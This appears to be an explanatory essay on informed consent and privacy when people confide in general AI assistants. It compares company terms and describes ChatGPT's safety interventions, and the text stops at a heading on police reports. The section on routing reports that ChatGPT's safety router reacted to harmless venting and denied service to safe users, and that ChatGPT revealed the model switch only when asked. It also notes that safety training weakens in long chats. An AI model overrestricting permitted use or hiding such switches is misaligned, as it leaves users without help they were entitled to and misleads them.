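# Informed consent and disclosure when people confide in general AI assistants

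## What consent requires when someone confides in an AI assistant

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. Surgeons, medical researchers and psychotherapists have to ask for it. The companies behind general AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, ask new users to accept their terms, and users normally make no other agreement. Many people then tell these assistants things they would otherwise tell a therapist, a close friend or nobody. Whether they have consented to what the company may do with that information, and whether it needs their consent at all, depends on what consent is.

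The use considered here is unstructured emotional self-reflection, which means venting, journalling or working through feelings with no programme, goal, diagnosis or professional involved. It is hard to separate from other uses. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for such support, and their purposes ranged from asking for a diagnosis to wanting company or help with a decision. The researchers excluded another 64 respondents, mostly for misunderstanding what "emotional and mental health support" meant. Users may not sort their own chats into such categories.

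People who download a therapy app know that its subject is mental health. Many of these apps run on scripts that clinicians wrote, and the provider can easily explain what the app does before the first exercise. Users of companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations, also know roughly what they are signing up for. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) gives Replika and Character.AI as examples, both built to foster emotional intimacy, although Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) count Replika as general-purpose in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. People mostly open a general assistant for some other reason, such as work or homework, and start talking about personal matters later, often without noticing the change, as Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Engagement-Optimized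 Care*. Because the confiding has no clear starting point, there is no natural moment to ask for consent.

### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding of those facts, voluntariness (freedom from coercion and manipulation), competence to decide, and authorisation (giving permission). Many writers call the last element "consent". In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) thought there might be more agreement on this list than on any other topic in the literature.

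They also thought the list made a poor definition. A doctor having a procedure she knows well can consent perfectly well even if nobody discloses anything to her, so disclosure matters mainly as the usual route to understanding. Going along with something is not enough either. In their example, a schoolchild who submits to a spanking from the principal complies but does not authorise it. On their account, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, knows she is authorising it, and acts with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control.

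Even professionals can forget that informed consent involves giving permission. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of US physicians connected the term with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to patients. It would be easy to make the same mistake about chatbots, because a company can publish an excellent policy, banner or chat message without getting anyone's permission.

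Voluntariness is a less serious problem here than it looks. Nobody forces people to confide in an assistant, but some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants could not afford a therapist, and the researchers call their continued use a constrained choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* gives a reason to be cautious about that objection. If a lack of decent alternatives voided consent, a very sick patient with only one unpleasant drug left could never agree to take it. Most adults who vent about their day are plainly competent to consent, but severe distress can weaken a person's judgement, and it may do so just when she is saying the things that matter most.

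### Clicking "agree"

Faden and Beauchamp point out that "informed consent" can mean either the autonomous authorisation described above or approval that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever those rules are. In their example, a nineteen-year-old, Carol, agrees after long thought and detailed discussion to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. Her consent is morally about as good as consent gets, but it is not legally valid.

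Clicking "agree" tends not to give informed consent, even though a court may well hold the user to the terms (courts do not always uphold such agreements). Typically she has not read the terms and could not say what she has permitted. The legal scholar Daniel Solove gave four reasons for doubting this kind of consent: people do not read privacy policies; those who read them do not understand them; those who understand them often lack the background knowledge to make an informed choice; and biases can skew the choices of those who have it.

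Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, respond to the part of this critique about ignorance. They accept that users are uninformed but argue that this matters little, because people have a right not to know. A committed Jehovah's Witness may tell his doctor to do everything possible and ask not to hear whether that includes a blood transfusion, and the doctor does not wrong him by giving him one. Someone who clicks past a privacy policy makes the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. That choice is also sensible, since by an estimate they cite, reading all such policies would cost more than $780 billion in lost productive capacity.

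Letting users waive the details is probably fine for cookies on a news site, but it works much less well when someone confides in an AI assistant. In Chomanski and Lauwaert's medical example, the doctors leave the details in a closed envelope, and the patient knows what is inside and decides not to open it. To waive information like that, a person has to know roughly what she is waiving. Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that internet users do know, and cite a survey in which 89 percent were aware that Google collects personal data about them. But somebody can know that and have no idea that a company might act on what she types about wanting to die. Also, a user who skipped the terms because she wanted help with her emails made a reasonable choice for that purpose, but she didn't decide anything about confiding her mental health problems, because they had not come up.

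According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually frown on blanket consent from patients and prefer that they give permission for specific things on a continuing basis. Commercial norms are laxer, and in most sales the seller has no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer understood it. Much of the disagreement about chatbots is over which of these two models fits. When someone subscribes to a chatbot for office work and later uses it to talk about her marriage, the arrangement has elements of both.

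### What a person would need to understand

Beauchamp and Faden limit the duty to disclose to material information, meaning what a reasonable person needs to understand to decide among the alternatives. For someone about to confide in an AI assistant, this seems to mean information about data use, safety interventions, and the system's limits.

Data use covers how long the company keeps the conversation, who may read it, whether it goes into training future models, who else could obtain it, and what others could infer from it. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) built 240 synthetic chats in which an AI model played a distressed user with a background taken from a national health survey. They told the model to treat personal details as private and not to volunteer them. A separate model then read each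 chat and tried to recover 21 facts about the "user". Between 33 and 41 percent of each profile was recoverable, and 239 of the 240 chats exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute. Real people may be more or less guarded than a role-playing model, but in these chats the instruction to keep details private did not prevent exposure.

A safety intervention is anything a provider does because a conversation suggests distress or danger. A mild intervention is showing a helpline number. The provider may also send the message to a different model from the one the user chose (routing), or have staff or contractors read the conversation (human review). The most drastic step is calling the police. A person who knew about these possibilities might welcome them, or might say certain things to someone else instead.

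The system's limits are a slightly different case, because the user is deciding how far to rely on the system, not authorising anything. It cannot examine her, it has no licence, and no clinician is following her case. Both the users and the mental-health professionals who took part in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) wanted such limits explained before a person becomes deeply involved. One user asked for something "as close as informed consent", even if that meant forcing people through a brief explanation. One professional wanted the explanation to include warning signs of deterioration.

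### Confidentiality and privilege

People who have seen a therapist, in person or on television, bring two easily confused expectations to an AI assistant. They expect confidentiality, which is a duty not to pass on what one was told, and privilege, which is a legal right to keep a confidential communication out of court.

The textbook chapter *Privilege and Privileged Communication* recounts a case that shows the difference between confidentiality and privilege. A client named Chase made threats against FBI agents, and his therapist, Dr. Dieter, broke confidentiality to warn of them, as her duty required. Prosecutors then made her testify against him, and the jury convicted him. An appeals court later ruled that her testimony had violated Chase's privilege, which still applied even though she had been right to break confidentiality to protect possible victims.

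The psychotherapist-patient privilege that the US Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) covers only confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist. Even a conversation with a human counsellor may not qualify. *Psychotherapist‐Patient Privilege* reports that a man named Romo told a counsellor about a threat to the president, and an appeals court allowed the counsellor's testimony because Romo had not been speaking in the course of diagnosis or treatment.

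An AI assistant holds no professional license. In a February 2026 ruling on attorney-client privilege, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair's Conversations With AI Bot Lack Privilege*, Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that the trusting human relationship on which privilege rests could not exist between a user and a platform such as Claude. Some courts have shielded chats that people wrote to prepare for a lawsuit, as Foley & Lardner describe in *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), but that protection is for litigation work and does not cover a person describing her childhood. A company can promise privacy in its policy, and the promise may bind it, but no licensing board enforces that promise as one would enforce a professional's duty of confidentiality. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy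 law, protected their chats as it would protect talks with a licensed therapist. HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and most chatbot companies are none of these.

### From an email to panic attacks

In an invented but ordinary case, Joan opens an account with a general assistant, accepts the terms and asks for help softening an email to her manager about a missed deadline. A week later she pastes in his reply and asks what he meant. Then she asks how to get through their next meeting, which she is dreading. By the fourth week she says she hardly sleeps. In the sixth she describes getting off a train two stops early because her heart was pounding and she thought she was dying. This has now happened three times. She is still typing in the same chat, so her manager's name, her employer and her symptoms are all in one record.

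Suppose Joan had taken the same troubles, in the same order, to a counsellor. *Informed Consent in Psychotherapy*, an article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, advises therapists to tell patients whatever is material to their decision, to do it aloud, and to keep returning to it, since neither party knows at the outset where the therapy will go. On that advice the two histories compare roughly like this:

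| Point in the story | What a counsellor would raise | What Joan meets in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Records, cost, the limits of confidentiality, other kinds of help, what to do in an emergency | Terms to accept, when all she has in mind is an email |
| The talk turns from the email to her dread of her manager | Whether she wants to work on this, and what that would involve | A reply |
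| She stops sleeping | Whether to change the aim of the sessions, and whether to see a doctor | A reply |
| She describes panic attacks | The treatments for panic, their risks, the option of no treatment, and whether she agrees to begin one | A reply, perhaps with a suggestion to see a professional |
| She hints that she may be in danger (if she ever does) | What the counsellor may have to do, and her agreement first where possible | Perhaps a helpline number, perhaps a safety check she cannot see |

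After Joan signs up, nobody asks for her permission. The helpline number is a notice, and she does not authorise anything by reading it. The suggestion to see a professional is good advice, but she does not learn from it what happens to the paragraph she has just written.

The same article warns that too much detail about consent can get in the way of rapport with a person in crisis. So on the day Joan came in shaking, a sensible counsellor would keep the discussion of consent short, having explained most of it at her first session. The assistant has no such earlier discussion to rely on, because Joan's first session with it was about an email.

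Someone who confides in an AI assistant may know a good deal from the news or from friends. She may also have no idea what such a conversation with a counsellor would have covered. Of the 270 people Luo and colleagues surveyed, 103 had never been in therapy.

### Nobody signs a consent form to write in a diary

Many people will find a consent procedure excessive. People have long written privately about their feelings without formal consent. Joan is an adult thinking out loud, and a consent procedure would treat her as a patient when she has not asked to be one. It might also put her off something that helps. Nearly all of Luo and colleagues' respondents said ChatGPT had been at least a little helpful.

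The bioethics literature supports this objection. Doctors skip formal consent for most routine care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a busy nurse who notices that a patient knows nothing about blood draws does not owe him a long explanation of the remote and minor risks of a clean needle. Grumbling to an assistant is often closer to a blood draw than to surgery.

But a diary needs no consent because no one else is involved. With an assistant, a company's product answers Joan, and the answers can shape how she sees her manager and herself. Vecchione and colleagues' participants complained of one-sided validation, which a notebook can't offer. The company also stores what she writes, on terms that she does not control and that the company itself may not fully control. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' chats for litigation, including temporary chats, and OpenAI objected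 that this conflicted with its privacy commitments (The Nation, 2025). The company behind an assistant may also monitor the conversation for signs of danger and act on what it finds.

A diary also carries risks, because a husband can read it and a court can demand it. But people who keep diaries already know these risks and know to lock a diary away, so they don't need a disclosure to tell them. Users of general AI assistants have had only a few years to develop comparable knowledge.

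Complaining about a deadline did not require the kind of consent that surgery does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for consent grows with the risk and impact of an action, how private the matter is, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. By these criteria, Joan's conversation came to require much more consent over six weeks, but she had agreed only once, on the day of the email. She was also using a product that Vecchione and colleagues say companies optimise for engagement rather than for users' well-being.

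## What companies' terms allow them to do with the conversation

The terms Joan accepted on the day of the email cover everything she has typed since, including her messages about panic attacks. Companies write these terms for every kind of conversation, and only a few provisions, mostly about advertising, change when the subject is personal.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, examined whether each company trains its models on users' chats, whether people can read them, whether they are used for advertising, and which suppliers and sister services receive them. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected privacy policies, terms of use, help pages and product announcements, along with the warnings and settings screens that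 users see. The study covers adults typing on ordinary free or paid plans, not voice chat, teenagers or business accounts. Where a company's documents were vague, he said so rather than guess.

Terms and privacy policies show what a company has reserved the right to do and what it has told the public. They don't show how often employees open chats or whether users take in any of this information. A clause that a company adapted from a rival is also weak evidence of what that company does. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports signs that companies copy clauses from each other and edit them lightly. In one example, the Claude and Grok clauses about users who rate an answer differ little except in the product name and a few nouns.

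Companies also revise these terms often. The ChatGPT row in the table, except for the settings path, is based on OpenAI's documents from later in 2026. The other rows show what Christakis found in February.

| Assistant | Trains on chats by default? | How to opt out | What happens after the user deletes a chat | Ads in the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, security, law and training data it has already de-identified | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
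| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity", which also stops Google saving chats | Google keeps copies that reviewers have seen for up to 3 years | No |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve Claude" | Anthropic removes it within 30 days, but keeps flagged content for up to 2 years | No |
| Grok | Yes | Separate settings on X and on grok.com | xAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | No |
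| DeepSeek | Its policy permits training; the default is unclear | The policy promises an opt-out but gives no clear path | No clear period for chats that staff have reviewed | None disclosed |

### Training

Christakis writes that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. He is less certain about DeepSeek in his table, but the claim holds for the four American companies. King and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), found the same default at all six US developers they examined, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI confirms in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that it still trains ChatGPT on conversations unless the user opts out.

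What users lose by opting out of training depends on the assistant. ChatGPT users keep their chat history and lose nothing. Gemini users who turn off "Keep Activity" generally lose the ability to return to a conversation later, as Joan has been doing for six weeks. If Claude users allow training, Anthropic can store their data in its back-end systems for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they refuse, although deleting a chat overrides the longer period. In January 2026 X widened its terms to claim a licence over the prompts and answers of Grok users on X "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks undercuts the training opt-out in X's settings.

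A user can also undo her opt-out without noticing. On ChatGPT and Grok, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer lets the company train on the whole conversation. Someone who has just received a kind reply might well press thumbs-up. Christakis counts "at least two" companies with this rule, but the problem looks wider. Gemini's setting gives full protection only to people who send no feedback, and according to *Position* (2025), rating one of Claude's answers triggers longer storage regardless of the user's training choice.

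Opting out of training doesn't affect models already trained on a user's chats, because a company can't reliably remove a chat's influence from a trained model. Opt-outs also usually don't cover safety work. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation, for instance, the company may use that conversation to improve the software, even when the user has refused training. People who confide about self-harm are presumably more likely than most to fall under this exception.

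The fear that a future model will repeat Joan's story to a stranger seems less pressing. Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book. But they could prompt the model with the book's known text, and the procedure could take a great many attempts. An outsider looking for Joan's chat would have no such text, and Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating private chats. I would not call the risk zero, and none of the companies guarantees that it is, but the company is much more likely to show her words to a stranger than a future model is to repeat them to one.

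### Human readers

All five companies reserve the right to let people read chats, for reasons that include improving the product, investigating misuse, handling support requests and checking safety. OpenAI binds its staff and contractors to confidentiality. Google and Anthropic say they separate a chat from the user's account before anyone reviews it.

That separation helps less with confiding than with most uses. A colleague could identify Joan from her employer, her manager's name and the train journey alone. King and colleagues cite a case in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw. Meta is not among Christakis's five, and one case doesn't establish how common this is. But reporters had to interview the workers to learn about it, because a privacy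 policy would not have revealed it.

Users generally can't find out whether a reviewer has picked their chat. Google is the most candid of the five companies about this possibility, and warns people not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis treats this warning as the benchmark for honesty and describes it as part of the interface, but he cites Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, which is a support page. A user talking to Gemini about her marriage could easily never see it.

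### Deletion, temporary chats and memory

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep material longer for safety, security or legal reasons. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove a copy that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training.

Google's terms are stricter on users in one respect, because once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google can keep that copy for up to three years and the user cannot delete it. Users can set Google to delete their stored activity after 3, 18 or 36 months (*Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron*, Psychiatric Times, 2025), but this doesn't delete the reviewed copy. Even with saving turned off, Google holds conversations for up to 72 hours.

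Anthropic publishes the most detailed retention schedule. The company may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the numerical score its safety software gave that conversation for seven. The score doesn't contain what the person wrote, but it does record that the software flagged something she wrote, and the company can keep that record for five years after the conversation's own limit has passed.

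Most of these assistants also offer a temporary or "incognito" chat. An earlier version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, states that temporary chats will not appear in the user's history or be used for training. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* adds that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and that saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one under the account's usual settings. Anthropic, Google and xAI also exclude their temporary chats from training. These chats are still not confidential, because the company receives the words and may have grounds to look at them.

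Timing is the bigger difficulty, because ChatGPT users turn on Temporary Chat at the start of a new conversation. Joan would have had to do so on the day of the email, when she had nothing to hide, or open a new chat later and explain everything again.

Several assistants now also remember details from one conversation to the next. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, calls memory an emerging "fifth boundary", though he did not study it systematically. With memory on, what Joan wrote about her panic attacks could shape an answer she gets months later in a chat about holidays. Some people will want that. OpenAI lets users turn memory off and delete individual memories, but it lists deleting a memory and deleting a chat as separate actions. Someone who has deleted a painful conversation should probably check the assistant's memories as well.

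OpenAI's help pages also seem inconsistent about whether a temporary chat uses memory. One page recommends Temporary Chat to anyone who wants to avoid using or updating memory. According to the FAQ, users can turn personalisation off when they start a temporary chat, which implies that it may otherwise be on.

### Advertising

Of the five assistants, Christakis found ads in the chat only in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, advertisers never see anyone's chats, and ads don't influence the answers.

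OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, give people who confide in ChatGPT some protection that the rest of the terms don't. The policies rule out ads in conversations that involve significant mental-health distress, grief, loneliness or relationship distress, or that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Joan's account of the train should therefore be free of ads, but her request about the email probably isn't. The weeks in between, when she dreaded a meeting and slept badly, are harder to classify, because OpenAI's system weighs how central the subject is and a passing reference may not count. The system also has to detect her distress in order to withhold the ads.

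OpenAI has already changed these rules once. At launch, it said ads could not appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics. According to Search Engine Journal, in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but kept the ban for sensitive personal conversations. An ad might now appear beside a general question about sleeping pills, but not beside an admission of despair.

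A larger gap concerns how OpenAI chooses ads, as opposed to where it shows them. If a user has ad personalisation and memory on, OpenAI may draw on past chats and memories to select an ad in another conversation. Its help page makes no exception for past chats about mental health. OpenAI states in its September privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which may rule out the worst uses, such as labelling Joan as anxious and selling her something on that basis. But I could not tell her from these documents that her sleepless nights will have no effect on the ads she sees next to a recipe, and Christakis also found no clear commitment on this point in February.

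Users' choices about ad personalisation depend on where they live. OpenAI turned personalisation on by default in its US test, but it does not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that asks people whether they want personalised ads; those who decline get ads based on the current topic. People who want no ads can pay for Plus or Pro, use temporary chats, or accept a free version with fewer messages and features.

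The other companies' positions could also change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, less than two years before the test began. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, although the trade magazine Adweek had reported a month earlier that Google was discussing them with advertisers. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads but says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit that promise. Musk has said he plans to bring ads to Grok.

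### Suppliers and sister services

All five companies say in some form that they do not sell users' data. Christakis rightly takes these promises seriously, since they mean that a data broker can't simply buy Joan's chat. Other companies may still handle it, however. In its September policy, OpenAI lists suppliers of hosting, customer service, analytics, safety services and more, all of whom must follow its instructions. Using such suppliers is ordinary business, and some of their work protects users. But the companies mostly describe their suppliers by category, so readers can't tell which ones see the actual words of a chat and which see only statistics.

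Gemini and Grok also pass data to related services that may use it for their own purposes. Gemini can exchange information with Gmail, Photos, Maps and other apps. Google warns that this information may concern religion or health, and says it uses the data to create "personal insights" about users and their relationships. X may share people's Grok conversations with xAI, and which policies apply depends on whether someone opens Grok inside X or in its own app.

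OpenAI has loosened its terms since February, when Christakis recorded that it did not share personal data for advertising across different companies' sites. On 30 April it revised its US policy to state that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI says it shares "limited information" to promote its own products elsewhere, and that wording does not suggest that this includes what people type. In May OpenAI wrote that it "may receive" information from advertisers to measure and improve ads, but by September it had broadened this to say that it does receive the information, for the purposes described in the policy as a whole.

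### How far these facts are from the conversation

ChatGPT users can see in the chat that an ad is labeled, and they can start a temporary chat with one click if they think of it beforehand. Anthropic asks new users at sign-up whether it can train on their chats, which is better than what most companies do, but users haven't yet said anything worth protecting. Changing the training setting later takes three steps on ChatGPT or Claude and four on X. Getting the free version of ChatGPT without ads takes five steps.

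The exceptions are harder to find than the settings. xAI explains on a help page, but not on the opt-out screen, that a thumbs-up can override the training opt-out. Companies mostly describe retention periods, human review and suppliers in policies and help pages, and reading one document is rarely enough. King and colleagues expected each company's main privacy policy to contain the essential facts about chats, because California law requires such policies to be comprehensive. Instead, they repeatedly found references to separate policies for particular products. OpenAI's September policy similarly mentions the right to opt out of training but links to another page for the instructions.

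Joan could also ask the assistant. Christakis tried something similar, asking all five chatbots, once each, whether unpublished academic ideas might leak to other people. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as changing the settings or leaving out the most original details. Claude gave the correct date of Anthropic's policy change and the correct retention periods, while Gemini's answer was generic. This was a very small test on a different subject, and chatbots can be wrong about their own makers' rules, but asking is probably the quickest way for most people to learn that there is a setting to change.

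A separate place for sensitive conversations would help protect them. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health and said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. It designed the feature largely around medical records and wellness apps, so a person complaining about her manager has no obvious reason to open it. Two months later, Christakis still saw no consumer feature that firmly limited who inside a company could read a conversation about someone's health.

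## What happens when the system detects distress or danger

Suppose that in her seventh week Joan types that she doesn't want to be here any more, though she may only mean the office. If the assistant is ChatGPT, the reply will probably include a helpline number, and if she has named someone to be alerted, OpenAI may message that person. If she had written that she was going to hurt her manager, OpenAI might have reported her to the police.

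The table follows OpenAI's descriptions in blog posts and help pages, except for routing, which users and journalists pieced together. It doesn't cover how often each step happens or how often the software makes mistakes.

| Intervention in ChatGPT | What sets it off | Who reads the chat | Who else hears | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Signs of suicidal intent, or a request for self-harm instructions | Nobody | Nobody | Immediately |
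| Routing (as of late 2025) | A sensitive or emotional message | Nobody | Nobody | At first only by asking the model; later from a label on some answers |
| Human review | An automated flag | OpenAI's reviewers | Nobody, unless the case goes further | Beforehand under Trusted Contact; OpenAI describes no notice in other cases |
| Ended chat or paused account | Signs of a fixation on violence | OpenAI describes the ending of chats as automatic | Nobody | When it happens |
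| Account ban | A serious breach of the rules | OpenAI's reviewers | A linked parent, if a teenager loses an account over violence | When it happens; the user can appeal |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | OpenAI's reviewers | The parent | OpenAI describes no warning to the teenager |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Talk of suicide that raises a serious concern, if the user has opted in | OpenAI's reviewers | The contact | At sign-up, and again before the review |
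| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk to other people | OpenAI's reviewers | The police | OpenAI describes no notice |

### Helpline messages

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. This raises few problems of consent, because nobody has to read the chat and the user can ignore the referral.

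A bigger worry is that the safeguard may fail. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and Joan has been typing in one chat for weeks. ChatGPT may give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partial remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A separate model now writes short notes, called safety summaries, about conversations that suggested danger, and ChatGPT uses them if a serious concern comes up later. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent.

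If Joan opens a new chat to put a bad night behind her, the system may still have a note about that night. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ordinary memory, which users can turn off. It says it keeps them for "a limited time" without specifying how long, and it describes no way for users to read or delete them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which the user can't correct.

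### Routing

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would move some conversations to a different model, and presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". The AI news site The Decoder reported that users soon noticed messages going to a stricter model that appeared under the name gpt-5-chat-safety. One user documented the switch and others got similar results. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona often triggered the switch too.

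Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models when a conversation turned to "sensitive or emotional topics". It switched one message at a time, and ChatGPT would reveal the switch only if the user asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch.

Some answers later carried a label such as "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", so users could see afterwards that another model had replied, but not why. The Decoder reported that the router was the biggest complaint among more than 1,200 comments when OpenAI staff took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. People said it had reacted to venting about work, to emotional remarks with no suicidal intent and to violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn it off. One wrote that it denied service to people "who are safe and want to vent/unmask in chat". OpenAI replied that it had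 a lot of feedback to work on.

The people who complained were unusually keen users, and most ChatGPT users never use the model menu. But Joan does vent about work. If the router had rerouted her messages in the third week, she would probably have noticed only that the replies had become colder, and she might have blamed herself.

It isn't clear how routing works now. OpenAI's April and May 2026 posts about distress and violence describe training ChatGPT to respond more carefully but don't mention handing a message to another model. OpenAI may have built the stricter behaviour into its default model, or it may still route messages without discussing it.

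### Human review and bans

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 28 April 2026) describes the company's process for human review. Automated systems flag content or behaviour that may break the rules. Trained staff, whose access OpenAI limits, then read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a fuller investigation or ban the user.

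Reviewers judge more fairly when they read the surrounding conversation, because an angry sentence can look very different in context. But they also see more of what the person confided. A reviewer who opened Joan's chat because of one remark about her manager would also read about the panic attacks.

OpenAI's April statement doesn't mention notifying people whose chats staff have read. In 2025, the German news site heise online asked the company whether the scanning also covered paying subscribers and people who had opted out of training. It had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Opting out of training is unlikely to exempt a user's chats from scanning.

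If reviewers find a serious breach, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, along with any others the person holds. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that users who break the rules can lose access. On 30 October OpenAI announced milder measures, which Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT teen safety*. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

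Users will almost certainly notice these measures, but they may not expect them. If a woman is working through her rage at a man who abused her, the software could easily classify her as fixated, and the chat might end before she finishes what she is trying to say.

### Alerts to parents

Since autumn 2025 parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, but they can't read the teenager's chats. If software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, and it shares only what they need to keep the child safe. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

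OpenAI doesn't mention warning the teenager in its description of the distress alerts. Not warning a teenager would be easier to defend than not warning an adult, because parents already make many decisions about their children's health. A fifteen-year-old who expects privacy may still feel betrayed, particularly if something at home upset her.

Parents who have linked accounts with their child may also trust the alerts too much and assume that no alert means the child is fine. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report in October that found the safeguards had failed to notify parents. The same month, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it.

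### Trusted Contact

Adults can choose a similar arrangement for themselves. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature stays off unless the person accepts within a week.
3. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that seems seriously concerning, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to approach the contact first.
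4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in. The message contains no details or transcript of the chat.

Of these interventions, the trusted contact feature comes closest to consent as Faden and Beauchamp define it. The user authorises one specific act in advance, probably while calm, and gets a reminder before it happens. The help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that if the warning doesn't appear, OpenAI will not send the conversation for human review. That assurance presumably applies only to this feature, since OpenAI has a separate process for possible violence. OpenAI's posts don't make clear whether staff read chats about suicide from adults who haven't named a contact.

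One weakness of Trusted Contact is that OpenAI describes no way to cancel an alert after the warning, other than removing the contact in the settings. The alert also reveals a great deal, even without a transcript. In the sample on the help page, the contact learns that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". OpenAI concedes that an alert may not reflect what the user is feeling. It also stresses that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond in time.

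Joan would also have to know that the feature exists. For it to help her, she would have to go into the settings of a product she opened for help with an email and choose someone to be alerted if she might be suicidal.

OpenAI does not ask the user to make such a choice before it writes a safety summary, reads a flagged chat, closes an account or contacts the police. It relies on the terms the user accepted at the start. The reason for not asking is obvious in cases of violence, because someone planning an attack would not agree to have it reported. That reason is much weaker for safety summaries and routing, where OpenAI is usually trying to protect the user.

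### Reports to the police

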